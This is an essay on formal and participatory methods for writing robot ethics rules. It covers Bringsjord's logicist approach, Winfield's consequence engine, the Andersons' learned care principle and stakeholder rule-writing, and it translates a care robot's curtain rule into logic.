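Formal methods can leave the choice of ethical theory open. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) leave it to the people in charge of the robot, who first select an ethical code. Philosophers would normally write this code in English. It can be a whole theory such as utilitarianism, a set of rules by ethicists who know the hospital where the robot works, or a mixture. Logicians then translate the code into a deontic logic, which has symbols for "ought", "may" and "must not", and add facts unrelated to ethics, such as how time works and where the wards are. The robot may perform an action only if it can prove from the code and these facts that the action is permissible. If the automated reasoning cannot settle the matter, the robot stops and consults humans.

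So the plain-language text comes first in time even here, and the formal work starts once it exists.

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the method with two robots on an intensive care ward. The first robot looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The best outcome, by the ranking they supply, is that both patients get their treatment. They consider four codes, and find out for each one whether it guarantees this outcome:

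| Code | First robot | Second robot | Best outcome guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | must end life support | no instruction | No |
| O | no instruction | must not delay the painkiller | No |
| J* | must end life support | must delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | must not end life support | must not delay the painkiller | Yes |

The result for code O shows that the logic can expose gaps in a code that a busy ethics committee might approve. Nothing in code O is objectionable, but it doesn't cover the first robot, so it guarantees nothing about the patient on life support.

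People, however, supplied the ranking of outcomes. Someone who thinks that five lives outweigh one would rank highest the outcome in which the first robot ends life support and the second gives the painkiller, and would find that none of the four codes guarantees it. The proof connects a code to an outcome that somebody has already judged to be good, and that judgement is the reason for choosing code O*. Fisher and colleagues make the related point that many of the leading logical systems can express several rival moral theories, so they do not expect the choice of a logic to settle which conduct is right.

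Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that robots will work with people who neglect their duties, and that standard deontic logic can produce contradictions in such situations. They note that proofs take time, but they thought a robot's whole theory would probably stay below four million formulas, which they considered manageable. The method also needs an ethical code to start from. They recommend that engineers keep robots out of life-or-death situations if nobody can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

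One of their reasons for using logic was that a machine could not work directly with rules in English. That was true in 2006, but language models have since changed it. Their other reason, which better language models do not remove, was that good performance on test cases does not guarantee good performance later, whereas a proof holds in every case where its assumptions hold.

### Constraints on form alone

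The philosopher Harry Gensler deliberately formalised less of morality than Hooker and Kim or Olson did. His formal ethics, which he introduced in a 1990 logic textbook and developed in *Formal Ethics* (1996), covers only the form of moral judgements. It adds four axioms to ordinary logic. In plain words, people should practise what they preach, evaluate similar cases similarly, be consistent, and take the necessary means to their ends. Philosophers of ethics hardly dispute these axioms, except perhaps the one about consistency.

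Gensler words such requirements as bans on combinations rather than as "if... then" commands. Suppose care home staff believe the robot ought to wake residents at five in the morning. The command "if you believe you ought to do it, do it" would require them to go ahead, however bad the belief is. Gensler's version forbids them to combine the belief with not acting on it, so they can comply by dropping the belief.

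Robot designers can use this as an easy check on a set of rules from any source. A robot fails the check if it opens the curtains for Mrs Jones but not for Mrs Smith when every other fact is the same, because a name is not the kind of general feature that can make two cases different. But a robot that never opens the curtains for anybody passes. The axioms also do not determine which general features matter morally. A person's skin colour is a general feature in Gensler's sense, and most ethical theories treat it as irrelevant to most acts, but that conclusion does not follow from the axioms. Gensler did not offer formal ethics as a complete theory.

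Fisher and colleagues report that Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a format that is neutral in a similar way. It represents a moral theory by which features of an option matter in a given context and which combinations of features are better than others. In the curtains example, the features might be the request, the user's clothing and the user's distress. A team still has to choose the features and rank the combinations, but it can see exactly what it has to decide.

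### A number scale for harms

Engineers sometimes make such rankings without setting out to write ethics. Until 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield thought that a robot could not choose its actions on ethical grounds. He changed his mind when he considered a simple case in which someone is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that a bystander can help because people can predict what will happen next. He and his colleagues gave a small wheeled robot a similar ability with a "consequence engine", a simulator inside the robot that tries out about thirty possible next actions every half second.

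The engine scores the predicted outcome of each action for everyone involved on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is safe, 4 is a collision and 10 is falling into the hole. If all the robot's options are equally safe for the human, the robot continues with its own task. If they are not, it picks the one that is least dangerous for the human, which can mean driving into his path so that he turns aside. In the experiments, another robot played the human. The ethical robot saved a single "human" every time. When two were heading for the hole, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Winfield noticed that it sometimes switched back and forth between them, because it could change its choice every half second, and saved neither.

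The scale contains a moral judgement that few people would dispute, that bumping into someone is better than letting him fall into a hole. A collision could score 1 or 9 and the scale would still express that judgement. The exact number starts to matter when a program adds scores together, as a later version of the engine does for groups of people. With collisions at 4, the robot would bump into two people to stop one from falling, since 8 is less than 10, but not three, since 12 is more. With collisions at 3, it would bump into three. An engineer who typed 3 instead of 4 would have changed the robot's ethics, and it is hard to see how a user would find out.

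Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built that later version to check it with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. The checker needed a world with a finite number of states, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that a human never fell if the robot had detected both the danger to that human and a safe path to them. They also calculated that one of the two humans never fell and the other fell about 72% of the time, mainly because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner of the very crude grid.

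They also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and had the checker try every combination of falls and collisions for the human and the robot. The engine never selects an action that leaves a human in the hole unless all the others would too. It puts the robot into the hole only if each alternative would do the same, or would let a human fall or collide with something. This is the order of priorities they had intended.

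The second result means that the robot would destroy itself to spare a human a minor bump. Dennis and colleagues recognise the problem and say that their language cannot yet make an exception for outcomes that are very bad for the robot and only slightly bad for people. The language also relies on somebody outside the system having chosen the priorities well. The verification is sound, but judging whether these are the right priorities requires a standard from outside the program, as expected from the validation argument.

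### Learning a principle from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, started from judged cases. They doubted that anyone could anticipate every decision a robot will face, but saw that ethicists who disagree about theory often agree about what to do in a particular situation, at least within a narrow field such as elder care. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in Scientific American, describes a method in which a program analyzes cases where people have agreed on the right answer and extracts a principle from them. Programmers then build this principle into the robot, so the learning is finished before the robot meets a patient.

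Their test case was a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine and can notify an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient refuses. They considered the duties to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each is what W. D. Ross called a "prima facie" duty, one that holds unless another duty outweighs it.

Hooker and Kim go through one of the Andersons' cases in numbers. The medicine would make the patient a little more comfortable, and skipping it does no harm. For each option, the three scores in brackets show how well it satisfies the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy, in that order, and a negative score means that it violates the duty. The first row of this table is their case, and the other two are made up to show how the learning works:

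| Case | Notify | Don't notify | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient would lose a small benefit | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | Don't notify |
| Patient would come to harm | (1, 1, −2) | (−1, −1, 2) | Notify |
| Patient would lose a large benefit | (0, 2, −2) | (0, −2, 2) | Notify |

The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a technique in which a program searches for a logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. "Always notify" gets the first case wrong, and "never notify" gets the other two wrong. "Notify if staying silent scores below 0 on preventing harm" fits the first two cases but not the third. The program can add "or scores −2 on doing good" to make the rule fit all three. The Andersons' program found a very similar principle, that a care robot should challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would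 severely fail to promote the patient's welfare.

They put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk and send an email. A doctor enters the most harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to occur, as well as the most good the dose could do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. As the hours pass, the robot recalculates the scores and reminds the patient when the principle favours a reminder. It emails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

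The Andersons' program learns a rule in the form of a sentence, which the robot can cite and a nurse can dispute. It therefore avoids Fisher and colleagues' general objection to training, that a machine which learns its morality from large amounts of data may be unable to explain its choices. The Andersons' method starts with verdicts and uses them to derive and justify the rule. This reverses the order of work described in the last section but still produces something close to an everyday rule.

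The method requires much judgement before any learning starts. Somebody has to choose the cases and the duties, and decide that notifying the doctor is a −2 violation of autonomy rather than a −1. The Andersons have written that they relied on ethicists' intuitions for both the scores and the verdicts.

### Whether the ethicists' verdicts can be trusted

Hooker and Kim object to that score. They hold that violating a person's autonomy means interfering with something the person has decided to do. The patient would prefer the doctor not to know, but a preference isn't an action plan, and an email to the doctor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. But if the patient lost some privilege because of the report, the robot would need the patient's informed consent in advance. The Andersons took their verdict from a book by the medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and Hooker and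 Kim could find no justification for it there beyond the two men's opinion.

Hooker and Kim's principles seem to require the robot to notify, though they do not say so. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying leads to more utility because it makes the patient more comfortable, and they find nothing wrong with it on the other two tests. The agreed verdict in the Andersons' case was the opposite.

A patient who says no and then learns that the robot has emailed the doctor may well feel overruled. Hooker and Kim can reply that the ordinary notion of autonomy is muddled and that theirs is exact. This repeats the dispute between Carnap and Strawson, which logic cannot settle. People have to work out in ordinary language what the duty to respect autonomy is supposed to protect before they can choose between a score of −2 and a definition that makes it 0.

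They also object to the arithmetic of duty scores. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. The value of her autonomy should not depend on how many people would profit from violating it. This is a strong argument against any system that adds up duty scores. It is less clear that it applies to the Andersons, since their published principle sets thresholds instead of adding scores. Such a program could in principle learn from suitable cases that no gain in share price justifies framing someone.

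Kim and colleagues argue for the general point with a dilemma about ethicists' intuitions. If these intuitions merely tend to agree with valid moral principles, nobody can confirm that without already knowing the principles, and anyone who knows them can give them to the machine directly. If ethicists instead perceive moral truths in something like the way people perceive truths of logic, as Ross believed, it is hard to explain why thoughtful experts so often disagree.

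The Andersons partly answered this objection before it was made. They use only cases on which ethicists agree, and they think a machine should not decide by itself where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim respond that not making a choice is also a choice. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, agree and add that keeping a machine idle gives up whatever good it could have done, such as preventing road accidents. Both points are fair, but they matter more for a car in traffic than for a robot delivering a pill, because the robot can nearly always fetch a nurse.

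Hooker and Kim's theory-first project also depends on judged cases. They present their test with examples whose answers readers already know, such as the stolen watch and the misused siren. If the test had permitted shoplifting, most people would have rejected it. A theory-first project therefore needs some trusted verdicts too, as defenders of reflective equilibrium would expect, although this does not make ethicists' verdicts reliable.

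The Andersons also proposed checking the result with an "ethical Turing test", described in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025). A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The test can reveal that a program learned the wrong lesson from its cases, but it cannot reveal an error that the ethicists share, so it would not satisfy Hooker and Kim.

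### Formal machine ethics in 2025 and 2026

Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines by 2020. But Winfield wrote in July 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that he did not expect any for some years. He described the subject as basic research by a very small community.

That community has been growing. The FEAR (Formal Ethical Agents and Robots) workshop (2025) offered postgraduates a tutorial with the aim of consolidating formal methods for machine ethics in the United Kingdom. Reporting from the next year's tutorial in Manchester, Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, writes that one organiser of the first workshop remembers only about five participants, and that economists, engineers, theologians and policy experts now come. Verifying ethical choices is still an open problem, which FMAS's *Eighth International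 Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists among the field's key challenges.

Several recent projects combine learning with proof. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a controller for robot arms in which a learned component estimates ethical risk and a symbolic component checks the decision. *Formal Raising* (2026) extends ethical verification from the finished system to the whole process of developing an AI.

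Researchers still disagree about where to start. At the Manchester tutorial, the economist Marcus Pivato discussed what an agent should do if it does not know which moral theory is correct. One proposal treats the theories as voters, giving each available action points according to its rank under each theory and choosing the action with the most points. According to Scallan, Pivato had little sympathy for the idea that adding up people's moral views could lead to moral truth. At the same event, Radu Calinescu presented the SLEEC approach, in which the people affected by a robot help write its rules before anyone chooses between moral theories.

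## Writing the everyday rules

Townsend and colleagues wrote the curtain rule using a five-stage procedure for turning general principles into rules for a particular robot. Their robot can dress the user and operate the curtains. It can also call a remote support team and watch for signs that she is unwell, as a human carer routinely would.

### From principles to a first draft

In the first stage, the team lists the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross's seven duties, which include keeping promises, making amends and avoiding harm, and add others from law, professional codes and ethics guidelines. They want a broad list, even if some entries follow from others. For the dressing robot they pick out doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy. These give a reason to do what the user asks and a reason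 to keep her out of view, but there is no rule about the curtains yet.

The second stage connects these principles to what the robot can sense and do, which the team learns by talking to the roboticists. No sensor detects autonomy, so the team chooses a proxy, something the robot can observe or do that stands in for the principle. Part of the result looks like this:

| Principle | Proxy | What the robot can do |
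|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The user gives instructions | Recognise speech |
| Autonomy | The user assents | Recognise speech |
| Avoiding harm | The user's physical health | Call the support team |
| Avoiding harm | The user's psychological health | Detect distress, offer reassurance, call the support team |
| Privacy | Nobody sees the user undressed | Work the curtains, call support by voice only |

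The team then asks what each capability is for and writes simple rules from the answers. The curtain rule first appears here, with no exceptions: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. Another draft rule is that the robot calls support by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. The user must be dressed because the support team would see them on the call.

A proxy captures only part of its principle. A user may say yes only because she is tired of being asked, and a robot that acts on that answer has hardly respected her autonomy. Townsend and colleagues accept this limit, and say that rules about privacy need not cover everything that respect for privacy involves. This is a good reason to record the principle beside the rule, so that someone can later notice when the proxy no longer serves it.

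Writing the rules can also lead a team to change what the robot can do. Calinescu and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta. After research into its norms, its designers added a mealtime reminder, a check on whether the user is busy with something personal, and a way to postpone the reminder. The resulting everyday rule is that the robot tells the user about the meal within ten minutes, or reminds her later if she is occupied. The rule sets no limit on how long or how often the robot may postpone the reminder, which matters for someone who forgets to eat. A team can remove capabilities too, for example by replacing a camera with a less intrusive infrared sensor if the robot only needs to detect movement.

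### Concerns, conflicts and exceptions

In the third stage, participants look for ways each draft rule could damage something they care about. For example, a robot that followed the first curtain rule would open the curtains even when the user was half-dressed. The team keeps the draft and notes the concern beside it. Lawyers are useful here because some concerns bring legal duties, such as collecting no more personal data than the task needs. An impact assessment, like those organisations already carry out for data protection, may reveal concerns the participants missed.

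The fourth stage deals with conflicts, where the robot ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, as when autonomy and privacy require different actions at the window. Townsend and colleagues decide which principle matters more in that setting and write the decision as an exception. They judge that privacy matters more while someone is dressing, so they add the first exception, with its explanation to the user.

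In the fifth stage, the team labels the rule as social, legal, ethical or cultural and records its effect on each principle with a plus or a minus. The first exception gets a plus for privacy and explainability and a minus for autonomy and psychological health. Because of the minus for psychological health, Townsend and colleagues rate the harm of upsetting the user as highly severe, so they add the second exception, for distress. This is better for her autonomy and psychological health but worse for her privacy. The team then takes the new version back to the third stage, and stops when another round would not make it more confident in the rule.

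The curtain rule would probably benefit from another revision. The plus and minus signs show that the second exception takes away some privacy, but not whether that loss is justified. The exception also gives users a reason to shout once they learn that shouting gets the curtains opened.

Teams should also compare their rules with one another. Another of Townsend and colleagues' sample rules requires the robot to close the curtains when it dresses the user, unless it is on the third floor or above. The rule about opening the curtains has no exception for height. On the fourth floor, the robot could therefore dress a user with the curtains open, but if they were closed and she asked the robot to open them, it would refuse in order to protect her privacy. The robot can obey both rules, but they treat the same exposure differently, and it is hard to think of a reason why they should.

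### Where rules come from

Law has the clearest authority of any source, since a team cannot choose to ignore it, but it covers little of what a dressing robot does in a day. Professional codes are more detailed and draw on long experience of care work. However, they are written for human readers, who can tell when a resident is joking.

Watching carers at work can reveal rules that nobody thinks to mention. Townsend and colleagues note that carers naturally ask permission before they start, close the curtains before dressing someone and make sure the room is warm enough. The psychologist Bertram Malle, writing in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), describes how children learn which regularities are strict rules by noticing how strongly other people react when someone breaks them. An observer in a care home could do the same. If a new assistant leaves the curtains open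 and three colleagues rush to close them, the rule is strict, whereas nobody may care which sleeve goes on first. Malle adds that observation works badly for norms that are visible only in what people don't do. An observer could spend a month in a care home without noticing the rule against reading residents' letters.

What people do may also be a poor guide to what they would accept. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed delivery robots through two districts of Seoul for a week each and found that pedestrians consistently gave way, while the robots rarely did. The pedestrians had little choice, because the robots sounded a horn or asked them to move, yet a team that took its rules from observed practice might conclude that people ought to make room for robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly seen people in public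 make space for robots and adapt to their movements. This behavior shows how accommodating people are, and perhaps how companies have programmed the robots, but it doesn't show that people agreed to give way.

Asking people directly avoids this problem but raises the question of whom to ask. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes a student competition in which one team designed a household robot, Jeeves, around the mother's priorities. It would not deliver alcohol when she was out. This rule is sensible for children, but another adult in the house might object to being refused a beer because the mother is out. The person who buys or sets up a robot is often the easiest to consult, so a team has to make an effort to hear from everyone else who will live with it, some of whom won't want to come to a workshop.

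Two published standards cover this part of the work, but neither contains a curtain rule. IEEE 7000, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, requires organisations that follow it to describe how people will use the system, identify its stakeholders, find out which values matter to them, rank those values, and turn them into requirements they can trace through to the design. BS 8611:2023, from the British Standards Institution, gives recommendations rather than requirements. It advises designers to identify ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, assess how serious the risks are, and reduce them. A team using IEEE 7000 would probably reach the curtain rule by asking what users value, and a team using BS 8611 by asking what could go wrong at the window. Either team would still have to decide what the robot does when an undressed user asks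 for daylight.

### A survey about a robot and a lift

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, used a survey to decide how a delivery robot should behave when it meets someone at a lift that cannot hold them both. AJung Moon, a roboticist and one of its members, describes the study in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). The person could be empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, and could be waiting for the lift or already inside it. The robot's mail was either urgent or not. Together these make twelve scenarios. In each one, eight respondents ranked four things the robot could do:

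- let the person go first and take the next lift
- stand there and do nothing
- say that it has urgent mail and ask the person to get out
- explain that it is on an urgent errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry

When the mail was urgent, the respondents as a group preferred the robot to explain and ask, and they liked it least when it did nothing. When the mail was not urgent, they wanted the robot to give way and objected most when it refused. Neither the wheelchair nor the heavy load changed the top choice.

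The researchers then used the answers to train a learning program. The program tried different behaviours in each scenario until it consistently chose the one that respondents thought most appropriate. That behaviour earned the largest reward, and the least appropriate one earned the largest penalty. The researchers also programmed a PR2, a research robot, to identify which of the twelve scenarios best matched its situation and to behave accordingly.

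Eight people are far too few to establish what the public thinks, and Moon calls the study a pilot. It shows that a team can get from a questionnaire to a working robot without writing a rule, but a rule would have been easy to write. "If the mail is urgent, explain and ask; otherwise let the person go first" gives the same result in all twelve scenarios, and a wheelchair user could read it and object to it. She might object that it doesn't cover what the robot should do if she answers that she is in a hurry too.

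Moon takes the popularity of asking as a sign that designers should perhaps work less on principles and more on robots that can negotiate. Asking lets a robot learn things its designers could not have known. But it also burdens the person being asked, and someone who meets six delivery robots a day may not want a conversation with each of them. The rules therefore need to specify when a robot should ask.

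### Norms for this setting and for this machine

A rule that suits an office lift may be wrong in a hospital. In his Robohub article, Malle observes that people effortlessly adjust their norms to the setting and their role in it, and know that punching someone is acceptable only in certain roles or situations. He expects robots to benefit from narrow jobs, since a care robot has to learn how to behave in a home for older people but not in a kindergarten.

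The writers of a rule should therefore state the setting it is for. The curtain rule assumes one user in her own home. On a shared ward, a second patient may be trying to sleep, and "the user" no longer refers to one person. Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, but this works less well when members of the community disagree. In a care home, residents, staff and visiting families may have different ideas about closed doors.

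People do not always hold robots to the norms they apply to humans, so a team cannot just ask what a good nurse would do and write that down for the robot. In 2015 Malle, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and colleagues published experiments in which people read about a runaway train that was about to kill a group of miners. Either a repairman or a repair robot could divert the train so that it killed one person instead. People expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. The participants were judging a story about a disaster, which is very different from everyday care, but a team that wants to know what people expect of a robot should still ask about the robot directly.

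These expectations may also change as people get used to living with robots. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, a paper from Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, treats what a robot should do as an ongoing project rather than a technical puzzle. It also says that ethical considerations can come regrettably late in design.

### What agreement can justify

Suppose that 90% of a care home's residents and staff approve the curtain rule. Their approval makes the rule popular, but whether it also makes the rule right depends on what kind of rule it is.

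Some rules are good mainly because everyone follows the same one. Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, gives the example of driving on the right. Traffic is safer and faster once everyone agrees on a side, and the left would work just as well. A robot needs the same kind of rule for which side of a corridor to keep to, and a survey or a week of observation can largely settle it.

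The curtain rule is different because the burden falls on one person. Even if most residents were happy for the robot to open the curtains on an undressed neighbour, she would still have a complaint. Their approval is some evidence of what residents find embarrassing, since they know this better than the designers do, and it gives the rule some legitimacy. But a majority can be wrong about what it owes to a minority, and counting votes will not show when it is.

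Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, study a care robot whose user refuses medication, so respecting the user's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. They map how people would decide, depending on how urgent the medicine is. People make the moral choice in advance, and the robot carries it out. The method shows what people choose, but Townsend and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the choice is morally correct.

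They try to improve the choice by asking people to use Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing as if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. A night carer would consider the medication rule as though she might turn out to be the patient who refuses the pill, or the daughter who gets the phone call. Experiments they cite suggest that people who choose this way are more likely to favour whoever is worst off. This corrects for self-interest but doesn't supply missing knowledge. A carer who doesn't know what it is like to depend on a machine to get dressed won't find out by imagining that she might.

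### Rules for the people who meet robots

A team that writes a rule for a robot in a public place often writes one for bystanders as well. Cheon and Shin noticed that delivery robots in Seoul sounded their horns only at people, not at dogs, advertising banners or other robots. The companies had, in effect, given pedestrians a duty to move without asking them.

The pedestrians were also making up their own norms. They touched the robots freely and fiddled with the antennas, and in one district some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Cheon and Shin conclude that social norms for treating robots are missing. A norm such as "Do not open the compartment unless the order is yours" would be easy to write. Getting passers-by to follow it would be harder, because they have never agreed to it and may never read it, so a lock would probably work better.

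Studies of honesty suggest that norms between people do not transfer fully to machines. In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) tempted people to cheat in a coin-toss game against a human, an on-screen avatar or a robot. In preliminary results, 200 European participants were more honest with the human, while 75 Japanese participants cheated humans and machines about equally. In *Robots’ Ability to Learn from Errors*, Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues (2026) asked people in an online survey whether they would report a billing error to a shop. People were more willing to report it if the robot that made the error could learn from it. According to the University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?*, a human cashier's ability to learn made no such difference. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and they may be less honest in practice.

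A written rule against cheating a robot might not help much, because people already seem to agree with it. In doctoral research, Petisca found that people consider it wrong to be dishonest towards a robot but expect to feel little guilt about it. In one experiment, participants cheated less when the robot showed it was aware of what they were doing. Designers may therefore reduce cheating more by changing how the robot behaves than by posting a rule.

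Rules for people need exceptions too, and the arguments about them can be just as hard. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, for disorderly conduct after she stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) recounts that she had made a habit of delaying the robots for a few minutes and had thought she had more rights than they did. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that she was protesting against the loss of work for human couriers and claims a constitutional right to do so. Even a seemingly harmless rule such as "Do not obstruct delivery robots" can require someone to decide whether it covers a political protest.

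### When people still disagree

Townsend and colleagues do not regard a lack of consensus as a failure. They suggest using whatever people agree on to state exactly where they differ, and adopting a policy for the conflicts that remain.

The team first needs to find out what the disagreement is about. Two carers who argue over the distress exception may disagree about how often users become distressed, which a month of records could settle. Or they may mean different things by "distressed", in which case a few examples will help. If they agree on both and still disagree about the exception, the team can limit the rule to the cases where they agree and have the robot call a person for the rest. Calling a person is practical for curtains, but not for anything that has to happen within seconds.

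Sometimes the user can decide. One of Townsend and colleagues' sample rules has the robot choose clothing that fits the user's cultural preferences unless she says otherwise. A similar setting for the curtains would let each user decide in advance how much privacy she wants, and other people would have little reason to object. Such a setting would not work for the lift, where two people want the same space.

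A team can also remove the capability that causes the trouble. If nobody can agree on when the robot should open the curtains, it could leave them alone, and the user would have to find another way to open them. This takes some independence away from a person who can't reach the window. Calinescu and colleagues go further and say that if a team cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, it should stop, because a robot that meets people's expectations is not feasible with the technology and resources available. This is good advice, though a supplier that has already spent its development budget will find it hard to follow.

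### Whether a rule is ready to translate

Before a logician or programmer starts work on a rule, the team should test whether two people, reading it separately, apply it the same way to new cases. Robinson, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Mock Scenarios as a Prospective Method*, did something close to this at a conference on robot law and policy. They wrote a short city ordinance for delivery robots. One clause required clear markings, with a phone number or website, to identify the operator. Sixteen people then read about an accident in which a robot veered into the path of a motor scooter. In the scenario, the scooter's owner called the number on the robot and reached an automated menu for ordering food.

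When asked whether anyone had violated the ordinance, four readers answered yes, four answered no and eight answered maybe. Only 40 of the 120 possible pairs of readers gave the same answer, the one-in-three rate expected if people chose among three answers at random. Participants in the study rated their familiarity with robots at 4 out of 5 on average, so the readers were not novices. But Robinson and colleagues had written the scenario to exploit gaps in the ordinance, so the result does not show how often ordinary rules fail. Still, this one awkward case exposed a fault in the ordinance and produced a better rule. One reader complained that the ordinance did not make clear what the contact information had to include, and another participant proposed contact details for a human with the authority to deal with accidents.

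For the curtain rule, the cases might include a user in a dressing gown, a user who is undressed but under a blanket, and a visitor who asks on the user's behalf. At least one reader should come from outside the care home. Two nurses who have worked together for years may agree because they share assumptions that are not in the text and that the programmer will not have. Agreement also does not make a rule good, since two people can apply a bad rule in the same way.

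The exceptions also need a ranking. The curtain rule has two, and the exception for distress overrides the one for undress. Suppose the team adds a third, that the robot keeps the curtains shut while builders are working on the scaffolding outside. An undressed, highly distressed user then asks the robot to open them while a builder is at the window. Someone has to decide whether the distress exception or the scaffolding exception prevails. In the structured language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the outermost exception prevails when several apply, so the order in which the team wrote them could decide the outcome without anyone having discussed it. Three exceptions can hold or fail in eight combinations, which a team can go through in an afternoon. Ten exceptions have 1,024 combinations, so the team would need a general ranking.

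Finally, the robot has to be able to tell when the rule applies. Kuipers illustrated the difficulty with a picture in which an older boy seems to be taking a younger boy's lunch money. A human viewer is fairly sure that this is bullying, but not certain, and Kuipers doubted that the computer vision of 2016 could pick up the clues. Software recognises far more now, but it still makes mistakes, and the team has to decide which mistakes it prefers. Users might ask for the curtains to be opened 1,000 times and be undressed on 100 of those occasions. If the robot judges their clothing correctly 95% of the time, then, leaving distress aside, it will open the curtains on undressed users five times and refuse dressed users 45 times. An engineer can usually reduce one number by letting the other rise. The people who wrote the rule should decide how many pointless refusals are worth one exposure before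 the engineer does, because that is a moral question. They should also say what the robot does when it cannot tell; here, it could ask the user whether she is dressed.

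## Translating an everyday rule into logic

Once a team is satisfied with the curtain rule, someone has to translate it into logic. Troquard and colleagues do this in small steps, and a careful reader of English could check most of them. In their starting text, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless she is undressed, in which case it does not open them and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

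### From the sentence to the formula

The translator first looks for words with two meanings. "Tells" appears twice in this rule, once for the user's request that the robot open the curtains and once for the robot's explanation of why they are staying shut. Troquard and colleagues change the words to "asks" and "says" so that the two meanings get different symbols.

They then give each piece of information a letter. As before, *a* means that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed, *o* that the robot is obliged to open the curtains, and *s* that it is obliged to say why they are staying shut. The full rule also uses *h* to mean that the user is highly distressed and *n* to mean that the robot is obliged not to open the curtains. The robot senses *a*, *d* and *h*, and the rule determines the other three.

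Following the logician W. V. O. Quine, they define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", or ¬B → A. The words "in which case" add what should happen when B is true. So "A unless B, in which case C" becomes (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C).

It is easiest to apply this definition from the end of the rule backwards:

1. "Does not open them and says why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them" becomes (¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*h* → *o*).
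2. With the exception for undress in front, this becomes (¬¬*d* → *o*) ∧ (¬*d* → the formula from step 1).
3. The whole rule applies only if the user asks, so *a* becomes a condition of every part.

The result is the final formula:

(*a* ∧ ¬¬*d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

The double negation ¬¬*d* means "not undressed", which is the same as *d*. It appears because the exception is ¬*d* and the definition of "unless" puts another "not" in front of it. In practice, the formula requires this of the robot:

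| Has she asked? | Is she dressed? | Is she highly distressed? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing, under this rule |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Keep them shut and say why |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |

The people who wrote the everyday rule can check a table like this without learning any logic. They might notice that in the last row the robot exposes an undressed user without warning, and decide that it should at least offer her a blanket.

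### Why "unless" does not mean "either... or"

"The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" can easily be read as two claims: the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed, and it does not open them if she is undressed. On this reading, exactly one of "the robot opens the curtains" and "the user is undressed" is true.

Troquard and colleagues argue that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not mean that Ana stays away when she is in Rome. If it did, adding that she may still attend remotely from Rome would contradict the sentence, and it doesn't. The philosopher H. P. Grice used this test to separate what a sentence means from what a listener reasonably guesses.

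In the curtain rule, the mistake would produce a contradiction when an undressed, highly distressed user asks for the curtains to be opened. On the "either... or" reading, the robot has no obligation to open them because she is undressed, but the distress exception requires it to open them. A contradiction entails every statement, so the program could conclude that the robot must open the curtains, must keep them shut and must explain why.

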